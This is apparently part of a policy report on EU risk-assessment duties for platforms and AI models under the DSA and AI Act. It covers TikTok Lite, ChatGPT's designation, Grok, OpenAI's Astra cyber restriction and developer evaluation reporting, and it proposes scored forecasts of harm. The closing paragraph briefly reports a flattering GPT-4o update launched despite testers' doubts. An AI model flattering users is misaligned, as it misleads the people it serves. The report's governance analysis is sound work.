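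We still don't know whether the rewards were addictive. TikTok pointed out that it had excluded under-18s and limited how many videos people could watch for points each day, but it's unclear how much these limits helped. Before the launch, TikTok could have offered points to a few thousand randomly chosen adults and compared their screen time and sleep with those of other users. This would have given the Commission some evidence about addiction, beyond the fact that a document was missing.

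### Chatbots under the same law

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first chatbot to face the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. The company could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide revenue for breaking the rules. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply and must assess risks including harm to users' mental well-being.

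It isn't yet clear how much of ChatGPT the assessment must cover. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes the new duties as applying to the web search function, which someone who confides in ChatGPT every night may never use. Article 34 also covers "related systems", so the Commission could argue that the assessment must cover the rest of the chatbot too.

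The classification came three years and nine months after ChatGPT's launch. A rule based on user numbers can't require an estimate before a new company releases its first product, because the product has no users yet. Such a rule can apply to features that OpenAI adds to ChatGPT from 2027.

Even a company that already has this duty may leave a product out of its reports. X has built Grok, an AI chatbot, into its social network. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children. The European Commission is investigating, among other things, whether X assessed Grok's features and sent a report before launching them (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act*). According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, none of X's three annual reports had mentioned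 Grok as a possible risk, and one had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also says that people made at least 23,000 such images with Grok and spread them on X.

The Commission opened that investigation in January 2026 and had not announced a result by early December. The missing assessment of TikTok Lite led to a quick withdrawal, but the law doesn't guarantee that outcome.

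### What the AI Act requires of general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has rules for the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and these rules can apply before a model has any users. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents.

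A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer first describes how the model could lead to a particular harm (risk modelling). The developer then tests the model and estimates the harm's probability and severity. The estimate can be a range of percentages or a word such as "moderate". Before release, the developer compares the estimate with a limit it set in advance and reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

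After release, the developer collects evidence from sources such as user complaints, incident reports and outside researchers. For its most capable models, it normally updates its report at least every six months. This process is closer to a forecast with a review date than anything in Article 34 of the Digital Services Act. But if the original estimate was "moderate", nobody can tell whether 10 incidents or 1,000 would prove it wrong.

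Developers who signed the code must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation would include manipulating voters on a large scale. Emotional dependence, lost jobs and a gradual fall in trust in the news are not on the list. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, and the code gives risks to public mental health, economic security and democratic processes as examples.

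However, the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A developer could argue that emotional dependence doesn't qualify, even if it affected millions of people, because people also become attached to weaker models, such as the one in the British relationship trial.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2026. It can demand information, restrict a model or fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

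The Act will also require some users of AI, such as public bodies that use it to help decide welfare claims, to assess its effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using it. In 2026 the EU postponed this duty to December 2027. A ban on AI tools for undressing people in images took effect in December 2026, after the Grok scandal. Enforcement of the Digital Services Act is further along, and fines for breaches of all kinds had reached €870 million by the end of August 2026.

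### How OpenAI decided to restrict Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in the Preparedness Framework, its own rules for dangerous capabilities. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical, the first time it had given a model that rating, and said only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. When it began releasing Astra two days later, the public version refused advanced cyber requests.

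The Critical level describes what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI therefore didn't need to forecast how many attacks would follow or how much damage they would do. Capability is a reasonable basis for a decision about cyberattacks, because the damage could be sudden and OpenAI can relax the restriction later if it proves too cautious.

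The same approach works badly for slow harms. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A harm qualifies only if it is immediate or impossible to remedy, among other conditions. Emotional dependence that grows over months isn't immediate, and OpenAI would probably argue that people can recover from it. There is also no obvious level of capability at which a chatbot starts to make people lonely. OpenAI could still block a launch based on the results of its tests for emotional reliance, but these tests cover only a model's replies.

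### Who evaluates social impacts

The Astra decision concerned a risk that developers test closely. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined how much developers report about their models' social impacts. The study drew on 186 reports that developers issued when they released models, 248 sources published after release, mostly by outsiders, and interviews with ten people who worked for developers. It covered seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

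Each topic received a score from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for an evaluation described in enough detail to understand it properly. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

This gap exaggerates the difference between developers' evaluations and outside studies. Reuel and colleagues found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each topic, so a study that didn't evaluate the topic was unlikely to be included. But they scored developers on all seven topics, giving a 0 for each one a developer hadn't evaluated. A developer that evaluated two topics and scored 2 on both would average 4/7, or about 0.57, while an outside study that covered a single topic well would score 3.

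The scores for developers' reports over time avoid this problem. Here are the averages for models released in the third quarter of each year:

| Year | Models | Bias | Environmental costs | All seven topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 2023 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2024 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

Part of the fall in reporting could be because different developers released models in different years, but reporting also declined within some companies. Meta, for example, described its tests for bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release. One interviewee said companies stopped reporting environmental costs because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product or "if regulation forces us", which supports making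 some evaluations compulsory.

Outsiders can test a public model for bias, but only the developer knows how much computing power it used or how it treated the people who labelled its data. Only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned those workers, and outsiders published almost nothing about them.

None of the seven topics is a slow harm of the kind this report covers. Reuel and colleagues left out effects on trust, inequality and employment because these depend on how people use a model. They also checked only whether developers reported evaluations in enough detail and did not assess the quality of the evaluations.

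### Recording a prediction and checking it

Developers can make an estimate much easier to check by writing down what they expect, how they will measure it and when they will look. Suppose a company is about to give its chatbot a long-term memory, and plans to start with a randomly chosen group of users. Before the launch, it could send a regulator this record:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
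| Prediction | An 80% chance that memory will increase the share of users who see no friends in a normal week by between 0 and 1 percentage points |
| Indicator | Survey answers from 20,000 users with the feature and 20,000 still waiting for it |
| Review date | Six months after the first group gets the feature |
| Response | Stop giving the feature to more people if the increase is above 1 point |
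| Access to data | Anonymous survey answers and records of use for approved researchers |

A company could try to avoid being wrong by predicting an increase of between 0 and 10 points. The interval score, a standard way to grade ranges, prevents this by penalising both wide ranges and misses:

$$S = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\; l-x,\; x-u)$$

Here $l$ and $u$ are the bottom and top of the range, $x$ is the result, and $\alpha$ is the chance the forecaster gave of being wrong. For an 80% range, $\alpha$ is 0.2, so each point by which the range misses the result adds 10 to the score. Lower scores are better:

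| Forecast | Score if the increase is 0.5 | Score if it is 1.2 | Score if it is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company: 0 to 1 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Outside critic: 1 to 3 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Vague forecast: 0 to 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

One result wouldn't settle who forecasts better. With groups of this size, the survey's margin of error is about 0.6 points, so a measured increase of 1.2 points could really be 0.7, which is within the company's range.

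The choice of indicator matters just as much. Scott and Jahangir (2026) note in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, but that it's unclear what share of the platform's AI-generated videos this was. If the number doubled next year, people might be posting twice as many such videos, or TikTok might be better at spotting them. Predicting the number of labels would therefore tell us little about how many fakes people see.

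Slow harms need later review dates too. A company might check for isolation after six months, then again after two years and five years. But the Digital Services Act requires it to keep the documents behind its assessment for only three years, according to PPC Land's *Systemic risk*. By the five-year review, it could have thrown away the record of the assumptions that researchers would need to find out why the forecast was wrong. Regulators could solve this by keeping their own copy.

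OpenAI has already registered forecasts of GPT-5.4's bad replies. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) calls for research into updating forecasts of AI's effects on society with evidence from field tests and usage data. Researchers outside the companies would need access to much of that data. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request it from the largest platforms, which will soon include ChatGPT.

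### When companies grade themselves

One objection is that companies benefit from forecasting little harm and then finding little. They may also choose an indicator that is easy to do well on, or leave out their riskiest product, as X did with Grok.

The Digital Services Act partly deals with this by requiring a yearly independent audit. Companies choose and pay their auditors, who still sometimes disagree with them but can't make them change. Scott and Jahangir report that Pornhub refused to check ages across its whole site, arguing that doing so would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor rejected the argument and rated its protection of minors non-compliant for the second year in a row.

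Audits also tend to come late. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose that outsiders examine a system throughout its development, when problems are easier to fix. These assessors would interview everyone from managers to the people the system affects, and review both test results and how the developer made decisions. Kim and colleagues tried this on a tool for sorting business documents and another for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. They don't claim to have shown that a better process leads to less harm, which would take long studies of many systems and involve all the difficulties of measuring harm after release.

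Critics also say that risk assessments become paperwork. Scott and Jahangir write that the 2026 reports are long, legalistic and hard to understand, and that they don't show whether companies are keeping users safe. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law analysed the first three years of reports and concluded that they were unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability in their current form (EDRi, *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments*).

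Regulators could make the reports more useful by requiring each to start with the previous year's predictions and what happened. A company that had predicted "low risk" would then have to explain what it had meant. Reuel and colleagues suggest standard templates, which would make companies easier to compare. They warn that publicising gaps could encourage superficial compliance, and that more reporting could burden small developers most. A regulator could reduce that burden by requiring recorded predictions only for the few features most likely to cause harm, though someone other than the developer would have to choose those features.

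Reuel and colleagues also suggest a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that report problems in good faith. Developers would probably disclose more problems with their products if victims' lawyers couldn't use the disclosures against them. But the protection could also weaken the incentive that liability gives companies to prevent harm. A narrower safe harbour could protect a company from penalties for an honest forecast that turned out wrong, while leaving it liable for the harm itself.

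Better forecasts won't help if companies ignore them. In a report led by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), experts who met in Singapore that year wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use those methods. For mental health, they want clear procedures for passing concerns up inside a company. But passing concerns up isn't enough, because OpenAI knew of its testers' doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update and launched it anyway.
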